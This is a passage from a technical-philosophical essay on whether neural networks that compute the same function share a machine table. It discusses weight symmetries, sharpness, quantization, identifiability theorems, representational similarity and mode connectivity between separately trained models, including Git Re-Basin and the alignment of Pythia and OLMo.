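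Singh's results give less reason to expect large differences when someone continues to train a finished language model. In a test on text with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, the twins' losses on new text stayed within 0.0008 of each other, though their functions may differ more than this suggests. When Singh averaged the weights of twins after training, performance got worse for twins trained from scratch with Adam, but not for twins that started from the public weights of GPT-2 small.

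*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) considers it reasonable to view a transformer and a copy with a rotated residual stream as the same network, because they give the same output for every input. It treats any difference in how they train as noise and proposes an optimizer that removes it. On the exact-weights view, this difference is evidence that the networks had different tables from the start.

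### Sharpness

Researchers have also tried to predict from the exact weights how well a network will handle new data. One long-standing idea is that a network will do better if training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than in a sharp one, where the loss rises steeply.

The one-unit network fits its training example whenever a·w = 2, and the steepest curvature of the loss there is w² + a². This is 4 if both weights are √2, but 100.04 if they are 0.2 and 10. The two networks compute the same function, so they do equally well on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling can make the minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp. They also considered defining flatness by the volume of the surrounding region of low loss, but by that definition every minimum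 is infinitely flat, because the orbit extends without limit.

In practice, sharpness still seemed to predict performance on new data. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) concedes that one can construct counterexamples, but cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures in which sharpness was among the best predictors. Others answered the original objection by redefining sharpness so that all rescaled copies get the same value. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such definitions, mostly on transformers, and found that they tracked training settings such as the learning rate rather than performance on new data. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different source. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) claims to prove that generalisation is linked to a version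 of flatness that ignores differences within an orbit.

Raw sharpness is a better guide to a network's future training than to its present abilities. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the curvature. That limit is 0.5 for the balanced one-unit network and about 0.02 for the other.

### Rounding weights to a few bits

Rounding can also make copies compute different functions. To save memory, engineers often store each weight with only a few binary digits. Three bits can encode zero and three evenly spaced levels on each side of it. Suppose an engineer rounds only the outgoing weights of the network 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1), with the spacing set to a third of their largest absolute value. These weights are 3 and −1, so the spacing is 1 and rounding changes nothing. In the copy whose first unit has been rescaled by 10, they are 0.3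 and −1. The spacing is then 1/3, so 0.3 becomes 1/3, and the output at x = 2 changes from 6 to 7.

Rotation can make rounding less harmful by spreading out a single large weight. The weights (8, 1, 1, −2) round to about (8, 0, 0, −2.67), because the 8 forces a wide spacing between the allowed values. A suitable rotation turns them into (4, 5, 5, 2), which round to about (3.33, 5, 5, 1.67). This reduces the sum of the squared errors from 2.4 to 0.6.

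One could count tolerance to rounding as another disposition that distinguishes the copies. But if every operation on the weight file counts, even the order of the units makes a difference. Setting the first number in the file to zero removes the weight 2 from the original network, and the output at x = 2 becomes −3. In the copy with the units swapped, it removes the weight 1, and the output becomes 8. Few people would think this shows that the networks believe different things.

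### How much of the weights a learner needs

The argument from learning therefore doesn't establish the exact-weights view as stated. Permuted copies compute the same function and will still do so after any amount of gradient descent or Adam on the same data. (If training involves chance, as when it switches off random units, the copies have the same probabilities of each outcome, which is all that Putnam's tables require.) GPT-2's redundant key biases are an even clearer case, because they affect neither the function the network computes nor how gradient descent changes the other weights. On the exact-weights view, each setting of these biases is still a different state.

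The argument does count against using whole orbits as the states of a network in training, as Dong and Cheng propose for shallow networks. A machine table has to determine the next state, or at least its probabilities, from the current state and the input. The one-unit networks at (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are in the same orbit, but the same training example sends them to different orbits. For ordinary gradient descent, the state has to include each unit's scale, but it can leave out the order of the units and anything else that doesn't affect later steps.

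With Adam, the next step depends on the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, so two networks with identical weights can move in different directions after the same example. A file of weights usually doesn't include these averages. The exact weights therefore omit part of the state, although in other respects they contain more than the state needs.

Which differences matter also depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues describe Path-SGD, a variant of gradient descent for ReLU networks that adjusts its steps so that rescaling makes no difference. They also describe "teleportation", which moves a network to another point of its orbit during training so that it learns faster. Without a specified training method, there is no single answer to what a network would learn from a given example.

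### Retraining as surgery

Most deployed language models have frozen weights, which raises the question of whether their response to retraining is part of their mental state. One could argue that it is by counting retraining among the rows of the machine table that are never used.

But the unused rows cover inputs that the machine could receive. A Coke machine can accept coins that nobody happens to insert, and a frozen model can take in texts that nobody happens to write, but no text changes the model's weights. To retrain it, someone has to choose the data, the loss, the optimizer and the step size, run separate software to calculate the gradients, and overwrite the file. A technician with a soldering iron could likewise change the price in a Coke machine whose dial the maker has fixed at ten cents, but the machine's present table has no row for what it would charge afterwards.

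This makes retraining look more like surgery than experience. If two people had the same thoughts and would react in the same way to anything they could see, hear or read, but their neurons lay in different places, the same cut could make one forget French and the other forget German. Their brains would differ, but it would be strange to conclude that the two people differed in what they knew or believed before the cut.

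One objection is that people learn through their senses, using mechanisms in their own brains, rather than through surgery. Hoel exempts humans from his proof because they never stop learning, and how someone would learn from evidence is plausibly part of that person's psychology. A frozen model, however, doesn't contain the mechanism that would retrain it.

Some of the apparent difference between the copies also comes from the engineer's choice of step size. In the one-unit example, one training step changes the output of the network at (0.1, 10) a lot, but barely changes the output of the network at (1, 1). If the engineer reduces the first network's step size from 0.01 to 0.0002, its output after one step is also about 1.02. Step size doesn't explain the difference in the two-input example, where the copies reach different functions however small the steps are, because one unit learns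 faster than the other. A defender of the exact-weights view can say that these copies have different inductive tendencies, and Putnam's remark about inductive logic gives some reason to count such tendencies as part of a mind.

The defender's case is strongest if a company retrains its model every week on that week's conversations. What people type then changes the weights, and the model and training software form a system that learns. The system's state includes the weights, ignoring differences that never affect its learning, and any running averages the software carries over. The same weights file on someone's laptop, without that software, is part of a machine that doesn't learn in this way. Putnam let one object have many true Descriptions, so the tables of these two machines don't contradict each other. But someone who asks what the laptop's model believes is asking about the machine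 that doesn't learn.

### Revising an answer within a conversation

Functionalists have good reason to count some readiness to learn as part of a belief's role. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France would normally stop believing it after reading in a reliable newspaper that the government had moved the capital to Lyon. A person who kept repeating "Paris" regardless of the evidence would seem to have a verbal habit more than a belief.

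A model can pass or fail this test with its weights frozen, because the evidence can arrive as text. Suppose a user pastes in the newspaper report and asks for the capital again. All symmetry copies of the model give "Lyon" the same probability, apart from rounding errors. If the user then adds that the report was a hoax, the copies also give "Paris" the same probability. They compute the same function on every text the model can take in, so they respond to new evidence in the same way and are equally good at spotting a doubtful source.

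The copies also generalise in the same way from their prompts. A user could put the lesson from the two-input example in a prompt, stating that (1, 1) goes with 4 and asking what goes with (1, 0). Each copy of a language model would give any particular answer with the same probability as the other copies, even if gradient descent on that example would make their outputs differ.

The copies keep what they learn this way only while the text remains in the context window. In a new conversation without the newspaper report, they all return to their original answer about France. To make the change permanent, someone has to alter the weights, either by retraining or by directly editing a single fact, and after that the copies may give different answers.

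## How far a function determines its weights

Symmetry copies count as the same on both the function view and the organisation view, because they compute the same function in the same way. The two Coke machines count as the same only on the function view, because they give the same responses but go through different hidden states. But those machines also have different numbers of hidden units, so the example leaves open whether two networks with the same architecture and the same function can differ by more than the order and scale of their units.

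A network is identifiable if every network with the same architecture and function is a permuted and rescaled copy of it (or permuted and sign-flipped, if the units use tanh). Any other change of weights that preserves the function is a hidden symmetry. Several theorems give conditions that rule out hidden symmetries.

### Reading the weights off a graph

Suppose someone can see the graph of f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) but not the weights, and knows only that the network has two hidden ReLU units. The graph has three straight pieces.

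| Range of x | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0.5 | −x − 1 | −1 |
| above 0.5 | 5x − 4 | 5 |

A unit that contributes a·ReLU(wx + b) can bend the graph only at x = −b/w, where it switches on or off. The slope changes there by a·|w|. The graph has two bends, so each unit produces one of them.

1. At x = 0.5 the slope rises by 6, so one unit has −b/w = 0.5 and a·|w| = 6.
2. At x = −1 the slope falls by 1, so the other unit has −b/w = −1 and a·|w| = −1.
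3. Each unit could be active to the right of its bend or to the left. If the first unit were active on the left, it would give the far left of the graph a slope of −6. The second would give it a slope of 1, and both together a slope of −5. The far left is flat, so both units are active on the right.
4. On the far left neither unit is active and the output is 0, so the output's bias is 0.

This leaves open which unit comes first in the file and how each product splits between incoming and outgoing weights, since the 6 could be 2·3 or 20·0.3. The network has seven weights, but its function fixes only five numbers: two positions, two changes of slope and one bias. The other two are the units' scales.

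### Networks with tanh units

A tanh curve has no corners, but a similar method works if x can be a complex number. tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2 plus any whole multiple of iπ. The term 3·tanh(2x − 1) therefore becomes infinite at x = 0.5 + 0.785i and at points spaced about 1.571 apart on the vertical line through it. The line's position gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight. Dividing π by the spacing gives the size of the incoming weight, which is 2, and the rate at which the function grows near these points then gives the outgoing weight, which is 3. This determines the two weights and the bias except for a sign flip of all three, which leaves the function unchanged.

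Zhao and colleagues credit the general result to Sussmann (1992) and to Fefferman and Markel (1993). Sussmann's theorem applies to minimal networks with one hidden layer. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function. This excludes networks that have units with no effect, units with constant output, or pairs of units that could be merged. If two minimal tanh networks compute the same function, they differ only by a permutation and sign flips. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, note that Fefferman later gave conditions under which a tanh network's function determines both its architecture and its weights.

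### Deeper ReLU networks

With two inputs, a ReLU unit switches on or off along a line rather than at a point. Take a network with inputs x and y and three units, the last of which is also the output:

A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(y)

C = ReLU(A + 2B − 2)

The boundaries of A and B are the straight lines x = 0 and y = 0. The boundary of C is where A + 2B = 2. Where x is negative, A is 0 and the boundary of C is the line y = 1. Where both inputs are positive, it runs diagonally from (0, 1) to (2, 0), and where y is negative, it is the line x = 2. It therefore has two corners, one on the boundary of A and one on the boundary of B, which show that A and B feed into C. If A and B both have incoming weights of 1, the slope of the diagonal shows that the weight from B to C is twice the weight from A to C.

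Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this idea to recover the weights of deep ReLU networks, up to the order and scale of the units. The result, as Zhao and colleagues list it, assumes in effect that the function changes slope at every boundary between linear regions, the areas of input space in which no unit switches on or off. The example violates this assumption, because where C is off, the output is 0 on both sides of the line x = 0. The slope still changes across enough of that line above y = 1 to locate it, but in other networks a later unit can hide an earlier unit's boundary completely.

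Other theorems establish which architectures contain identifiable networks. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, considered architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, and for each one constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and rescaling. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that networks without hidden symmetries also exist in every architecture where no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem requires only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. It also shows that the identifiable networks fill an open region of weight space, so a small enough change to the weights of one of them produces another identifiable network.

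The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not networks. An open region can be a small part of parameter space, and they found that the same architecture can have one open region of identifiable networks and another of networks with hidden symmetries, even when no narrower network could compute the same functions. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether a particular trained network is identifiable.

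### Spare units and extra dimensions

The simplest hidden symmetries involve redundant units. If a third hidden unit is added to f with an outgoing weight of 0, its incoming weight and bias can have any values. If it instead duplicates the first unit, the first unit's outgoing weight of 3 can be split between the two copies as 1 and 2, or as 10 and −7. Two extra units could add ReLU(x − 7) − ReLU(x − 7), which is always 0 and remains so if both 7s are replaced with the same number.

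Dead units, which never switch on, also allow different weights to compute the same function. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(−h − 1), where h is the activation of an earlier ReLU unit. Since h is never negative, the unit always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can be anything, and its incoming weight and bias can also change as long as both stay negative.

These freedoms add dimensions to the set of equivalent weights. An identifiable network with one input and three hidden units has ten weights, and its rescaled copies form a three-dimensional surface, with one dimension for each unit's scale. If the third unit has an outgoing weight of 0, the equivalent networks form a four-dimensional set, with two dimensions for the scales of the first two units and two for the third unit's incoming weight and bias.

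Functional dimension measures the same thing by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. It is calculated as the rank of a matrix containing the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at many inputs. For the identifiable three-unit network, it is 10 − 3 = 7. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the maximum functional dimension of any ReLU architecture that meets their width condition is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units.

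If a network computes f with an unused third unit, its functional dimension is only 6. Five of the directions come from f itself, and the sixth comes from giving the third unit a non-zero outgoing weight. If the third unit is instead a duplicate of the first, the functional dimension is 5, because nudging one copy has the same first-order effects as nudging the other. Both networks compute f, so functional dimension can vary among networks with the same function.

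Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of ReLU networks with random starting weights. Their experiments suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider. Language models are both very wide and very deep, so it is unclear whether their size makes hidden symmetries more or less likely. The networks were also untrained, and full functional dimension rules out only hidden symmetries that let the weights change continuously while the function stays the same. An isolated set of weights elsewhere in weight space could still compute the same function.

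### Hidden symmetries without spare units

Such twins can exist even if every unit is necessary. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Both sides are 0 up to x = 0, rise steadily to 1 at x = 1 and stay there. The graph has two bends, so no single unit could produce it. But the slope changes at the bends are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so both units can change direction without tilting the far left of the graph, and step 3 of the recovery method fails.

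| x | Hidden state, left-hand network | Hidden state, right-hand network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| −1 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The left-hand network has the same hidden state for −2 and −1, while the right-hand network has different ones, so the states can't match one to one. The networks share an architecture and compute the same function, but they have different tables on the organisation view. Minimising an automaton leads to a single smallest machine, but a function can have more than one smallest network. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that smallest networks can differ by more than order, sign and scale.

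The exchange also works for GPT-2's activation function, because GELU(z) = z + GELU(−z). But it requires an exact cancellation, which random weights have zero probability of producing.

A second kind of hidden symmetry needs no such coincidence. With two hidden layers of one unit each,

ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − t) = ReLU(x)

for every t from 0 upwards. The inner unit switches on at x = −t, but the outer unit stays off until x = 0, so the inner bend never shows in the output. With t = 0, the inputs −0.5 and −2 lead to the same hidden states. With t = 1, the inner unit has an activation of 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second. Varying t therefore gives one function a whole range of organisations.

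Observing either layer separately would reveal t, since the inner unit switches on at −t and the outer one when its input reaches t. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. This may help explain the experiment by Grigsby and colleagues. Each additional layer may hide an earlier bend, whereas in a wide layer the units that receive that bend are less likely to all be off at the same time.

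### Complete lists of symmetries

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that permutation and positive rescaling are, in one sense, the only symmetries of ReLU networks. The theorem is about rules that take any setting of an architecture's weights and return another with the same function. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer. A channel is a group of units that share weights, or a single unit in a fully connected layer. The rules must be quasianalytic, a smoothness condition under which a rule's behavior in one small region of weight space determines its behavior everywhere.

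This is compatible with hidden symmetries, because the same change to the weights can preserve one network's function and alter another's. Adding 1 to the inner bias and subtracting 1 from the outer one preserves ReLU(ReLU(x)). The same change turns ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1) into ReLU(ReLU(x + 1)), and the output at x = −0.5 drops from 1 to 0.5. Deng and colleagues explain that such redundancies, which belong to particular weight settings, can't extend to a quasianalytic recipe for the whole space. An architecture's list of symmetries can therefore be complete even though some of its networks have additional ones. Showing that two networks with the same function share an organisation requires a theorem about those networks, not only about recipes for the architecture.

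### Equal functions with different hidden activity

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by asking which inputs produce similar activity in each. One way to measure similarity is to multiply the hidden activations for two inputs, unit by unit, and add up the products. These sums, taken for all pairs of inputs, form the representational similarity matrix. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of 0 can greatly change this matrix without changing the network's output. The table shows the sums for f, and for f with such a unit, ReLU(20 − 10x), added.

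| Pair of inputs | f | f with the unused unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 202 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 |

In f, the most similar pair is 1 and 2. With the unused unit, the most similar pair is 0 and 1, though the output for each input is unchanged.

Theiss and colleagues studied this freedom in networks with one hidden layer. They showed that all the symmetries they consider affect hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling units. When two-unit ReLU networks learned XOR, they arrived at six solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues then built pairs of wider networks that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated similarity matrices, and other pairs that computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

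As a network gets wider, the range of its possible correlations with any fixed reference matrix grows to a limit that is the same for every function. If there are few inputs compared with the number of coordinates in each, the range runs almost from −1 to 1. For ten such inputs, 44 units more than the minimum are enough to reach this range. A high correlation between a wide network and a brain recording is therefore weak evidence about what the network computes, unless one knows something about how training led to that network rather than an equivalent one.

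Networks with different similarity matrices can have the same organisation. Rescaling the first unit of f by 10 raises the sum for inputs 1 and 2 from 9 to 306, but the hidden states still match one to one. Adding the unused unit does change the organisation, unless one ignores units that have no effect on the output. Ignoring them, like merging redundant states, has the drawback of erasing the inner responses of a model whose output weights are zero.

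A preference for small weights can remove much of the freedom. In the networks of a given width that compute f with the smallest sum of squared weights, any unused unit has zero weights, because other values would add to the sum without affecting the output. Each remaining unit has balanced incoming and outgoing weights. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under further conditions on the units, all these minimal networks have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, pushes networks towards this minimum. But the theorem applies only to networks that reach it exactly, and Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their list of symmetries is exhaustive.

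### What mathematicians have proved about transformers

For a single attention layer, the results are in one respect stronger than those for ReLU networks. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) identified when two sets of weights give such a layer the same function, and Tran and colleagues extended the result to rotary position encoding. The theorem for plain attention has two conditions. Each head's Q, K, V and O matrices must have the highest rank the head's size allows, and no two heads may have the same product QKᵀ. Almost all weight settings satisfy both. Two layers that meet these conditions and compute the same function must have the same number of heads and can differ only by the known symmetries of attention.

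The proof starts by subtracting one layer from the other. If both compute the same function, the result is a layer that contains the heads of both and always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with different patterns of scores can't cancel one another, so each head in the first layer must have a partner in the second with the same pattern of scores and the same product of value and output matrices. The partners' matrices can then differ only by changes that preserve both. With rotary encoding, the patterns must match at every distance between tokens, so fewer changes are possible.

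Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved a similar theorem for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Their result is local, meaning that it describes all the equivalent weight settings near a given one but not those further away. Its formula also doesn't include rotary encoding. Neither theorem covers models that combine grouped queries with rotary encoding, such as TinyLlama.

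Results for single layers don't automatically carry over to a whole transformer, but Nguyen and Montúfar show that they do under a condition they call compositional identifiability. This condition requires that two settings of the weights give the whole network the same function exactly when they give each part the same function. Even multiplication violates it, since multiplying by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying by 1 and then by 6, although both steps differ. Rotating a transformer's residual stream also violates it, because the rotation changes each layer's function but not the whole model's.

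A theorem for transformers would therefore need a weaker condition, perhaps that the parts are the same except for such rotations. Tran and colleagues knew of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. So nobody has shown that a language model's function determines its internal organisation, even among models with the same architecture.

### Where the two views agree and where they part

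If a network is identifiable, the only networks with its architecture and function are symmetry copies, whose hidden states match its own one to one. Conversely, networks whose states and outputs match always compute the same function. The same networks of that architecture therefore share its table under both the function view and the organisation view, so a functionalist considering only those networks doesn't have to choose between the two views. Under the exact-weights view, the copies still count as different, since identifiability theorems don't fix the order of the units.

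But most of the theorems assume that inputs can vary continuously, and a language model's inputs are texts, which are discrete. In the Coke machine, for example, *c* and *s* are always 0 or 1, so unit A = max(0, *c* − *s*) could also be max(0, *c* − 2*s*) or max(0, *c* − 100*s*). Neither change is a rescaling, yet both leave the machine's hidden states and responses the same.

Zhao and colleagues mention conditions under which a ReLU network's outputs on only part of the input space are enough to identify it. GPT-3 can take far more possible texts as input than it has weights, so its probabilities on all of them might in principle determine the weights up to symmetry, but no theorem establishes this.

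Networks with different architectures can compute the same function and still work differently, as the Coke machines do. But Grillo and Montúfar found that most ReLU architectures have an open region of weights whose functions no shallower network can compute, however wide it is, unless the shallower network's weights are exceptional in some way. So it is sometimes possible to infer from a function that many layers produced it. This result also depends on continuous inputs, because a network with one hidden layer can compute any lookup table for a finite set of texts.

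The theorems also require exact agreement. Suppose someone adds two units to f that together contribute

1000·ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.000001)

The sum never exceeds 0.001, so the output hardly changes, even though each new unit has an outgoing weight of 1000 or −1000 and an activation of about 2 at x = 2. A test that rounded outputs to two decimal places would often show no difference between the old network and the new one. Since separate training runs usually produce networks that agree only approximately, we can't use identifiability theorems to determine whether those networks have the same organisation.

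## Whether separate training runs reach the same function and organisation

Training runs that use the same architecture and data, but different random starting weights or data order, usually score about equally well. Models with equal scores can still differ. Suppose two language models each answer 90 of 100 quiz questions correctly. If the questions they get wrong have none in common, they disagree on 20 of the 100. If they fail on the same ten, they may still give different wrong answers, or the same answers with different probabilities. Even if every probability matched, one model might calculate an answer that the other has memorised. Accuracy, individual outputs and internal organisation therefore need separate tests.

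### Equal scores, different answers

In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen further trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

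A model that outputs "yes" whenever two sentences share their words will do well on ordinary examples but fail on the doctor and lawyer example. The runs computed different functions, but the difference showed only on inputs where this rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

PolyPythias, from 2025, is the most relevant collection of language models trained from scratch. It contains 45 new models, trained with nine new random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The paper compares them with the five existing Pythia models of those sizes. Apart from a few outliers, training went much the same way for every seed. This suggests that average performance depends little on the seed, but two models can follow the same learning curve and still give different probabilities for a particular text.

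Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained 1,000 networks of one design to sort images into 100 classes and measured how much pairs of networks disagreed on individual outputs. Their measure, mutual information, is the uncertainty of the pair's averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the two separate predictions. If both networks assign 90% to cat and 10% to dog, it is 0. If one of them instead assigns 10% to cat and 90% to dog, the averaged prediction is 50–50 and the measure is about 0.37.

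Averaged over the test pictures, the pairs' values ranged from about 0.10 to 0.12, whereas symmetry copies would have scored 0. Laurent and colleagues conclude that large networks seem never to converge to symmetric versions of one another, however many such versions exist. Their accuracy figures also support this, since averaging the predictions of ten copies of one function would not improve accuracy. With one method, a single trained network got 74.2% of the pictures right, while averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks got 79.5%.

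The networks disagreed more on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the 100 classes. A pair's disagreement on familiar pictures didn't predict its disagreement on these. A test on ordinary inputs may therefore miss much of the difference between two machine tables. Language models are trained on far more data than these classifiers were and may agree more closely, but the results give no reason to expect exact agreement.

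### The barrier between two networks

Another way to compare two runs is to mix their weights. If network A has weights *w_A* and network B has weights *w_B*, then

(1 − λ)·*w_A* + λ·*w_B*

describes a straight line between them as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. If it is about zero, researchers call the networks linearly mode connected.

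The network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) outputs 1 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 3. If those outputs are the targets, f and a copy with its two units swapped both have a loss of 0. Averaging their weights gives 2·ReLU(1.5x), which outputs 3 and 9. Each output is off by 2, so the mean squared error is 4. This is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks' weights, so the barrier is 4. Swapping the copy's units back removes the barrier because both networks then have the same weights.

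In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by separate runs of stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose members can have their units reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two of them. If they are right, these solutions appear to lie in many valleys only because their units are ordered differently, and reordering the units would place them all in one valley.

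Their main evidence was that barriers between separate runs looked statistically just like barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, point out that the same result would appear if the runs lay in several different valleys with barriers everywhere. To support the conjecture, someone had to find the reorderings and show that they remove the barriers.

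### Matching the units of two networks

*Git Re-Basin* does this with three methods, the fastest of which uses only the weights. Suppose B is a separate run that has learned nearly the same two units as A, but in the opposite order.

| Network | Unit 1: in, bias, out | Unit 2: in, bias, out | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 3 | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| B | 1.1, 0.9, −1 | 1.9, −1, 3.1 | 0.79 |

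The method scores a pairing of units by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the products. Pairing the units in their existing order gives −1.7 − 2.2 = −3.9. Pairing A's first unit with B's second, and A's second with B's first, gives 14.1 + 3 = 17.1. The second score is higher, so the method swaps B's units. Averaging the weights after the swap gives a network that outputs about 0.90 at x = 1, compared with about 3.02 without the swap.

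In a deeper network, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They settle for a shortcut:

1. Pick a layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Find the order of its units that gives the highest score, which is a standard assignment problem with fast solutions.
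3. Go on to the next layer, and keep going round until no layer's score improves.

This took three seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. When the researchers shuffled a network's units in a known way, the method recovered the exact order within three or four rounds. Their second method pairs units with similar activations on the data. The third is much slower and searches for the order that most reduces the loss of the averaged network.

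All three methods removed the barrier between networks that recognise handwritten digits. For ResNets, a common type of image classifier, a barrier remained at the normal layer width, but it shrank to zero as the researchers widened the layers. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. The methods failed early in training and with some learning rates.

A failure to find the right reordering can't refute the conjecture. ResNet50, which Ainsworth and colleagues used for ImageNet, has about 10^55,109 reorderings, and the right one may be among those nobody tried. But in narrow networks, runs may also differ in something besides the order of the units.

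Theory supports the conjecture's general idea in a much simpler case. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers linear networks, which have no activation rule, with invertible weight matrices. The perfect solutions can fall into separate regions, depending on the sign of a matrix's determinant, and swapping two units flips that sign. The paper proves that a path of perfect solutions connects any two perfect solutions after their units are suitably reordered. The path may be curved, so the theorem doesn't rule out a barrier on the straight line between them.

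If the states of network A match those of B one to one, and those of B match those of C, then A's match C's too, but low barriers don't have to carry over in this way. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has its own suitable reordering. In the strong form, each network would have one reordering that connects it with all the others. The paper found some evidence that the strong form may hold for very wide networks, since barriers among three networks fell as their width increased. Until the strong form is established, "no barrier after reordering" can't serve as a definition of having the same machine table.

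### Aligning transformers

Reordering neurons is less effective for aligning transformers, whose symmetries also include rotations of the residual stream and changes inside each attention head. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used this wider set and reported the first straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models. They also found that paths improved when they allowed transformations that only roughly preserve a model's function. Such transformations are not symmetries, so a path found with them starts from a model whose function has changed.

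Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to models with up to 7 billion weights. They first matched the two models by the similarity of their weights. Then they kept the order of heads and units fixed and used gradient descent to adjust both models' rotations and other continuous symmetries, so that mixtures of the two would predict text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as well as possible.

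Their results are in perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Model pair | Perplexity of the two models | Worst mixture before alignment | Worst mixture after alignment | Barrier before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 22.3 and 24.5 | about 3,450 | 33.8 | 4.99 and 0.37 |
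| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.7 and 17.6 | about 1,760 | 22.3 | 4.60 and 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 13.2 and 13.0 | about 558 | 15.7 | 3.74 and 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 10.8 and 11.6 | about 36,400 | 51.8 | 8.10 and 1.53 |

Mixing the models before alignment nearly destroys their performance. After alignment, the worst mixture of the largest Pythia pair performs only slightly worse than either model. The similarly sized OLMo pair still has a substantial barrier after alignment. Li and Shen suggest that differences in data, starting weights or the course of training may explain why.

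These pairs are an imperfect test of separate runs because their training data also differed. One Pythia model of each size was trained on a collection of texts called the Pile, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. This makes the low barriers more impressive in one way, but the remaining barriers may come from the difference in data, so we can't attribute them to the random seed.

The alignment is probably also fitted to WikiText in particular. Matching by weight similarity alone hardly helped, and raised the barrier for the 410-million-parameter pair from 4.99 to 5.65. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the alignment on WikiText. After that training, a nine-to-one mixture of the two 6.9-billion-parameter models had a perplexity of about 9.7, much better than the 13 that each model had alone. Applying a symmetry cannot improve a model, but choosing among millions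 of possible alignments by how well the mixtures predict Wikipedia can produce mixtures that predict it better than either model.

The same models did much worse on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, the original 1-billion Pythia got 83.9% right, the aligned mixture 64.4%, and the unaligned one 35.5%. On a set of easy school science questions, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. Averaging the two models' weights therefore didn't preserve everything they have in common.

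Li and Shen also show how much a result can depend on the search. Adjusting both models gave lower barriers than adjusting only one. Yet they prove that any pair of adjustments has the same effect as a single adjustment to one of the models, so the one-sided search could have found the same paths as the two-sided search but didn't.

### Barriers and functions can come apart

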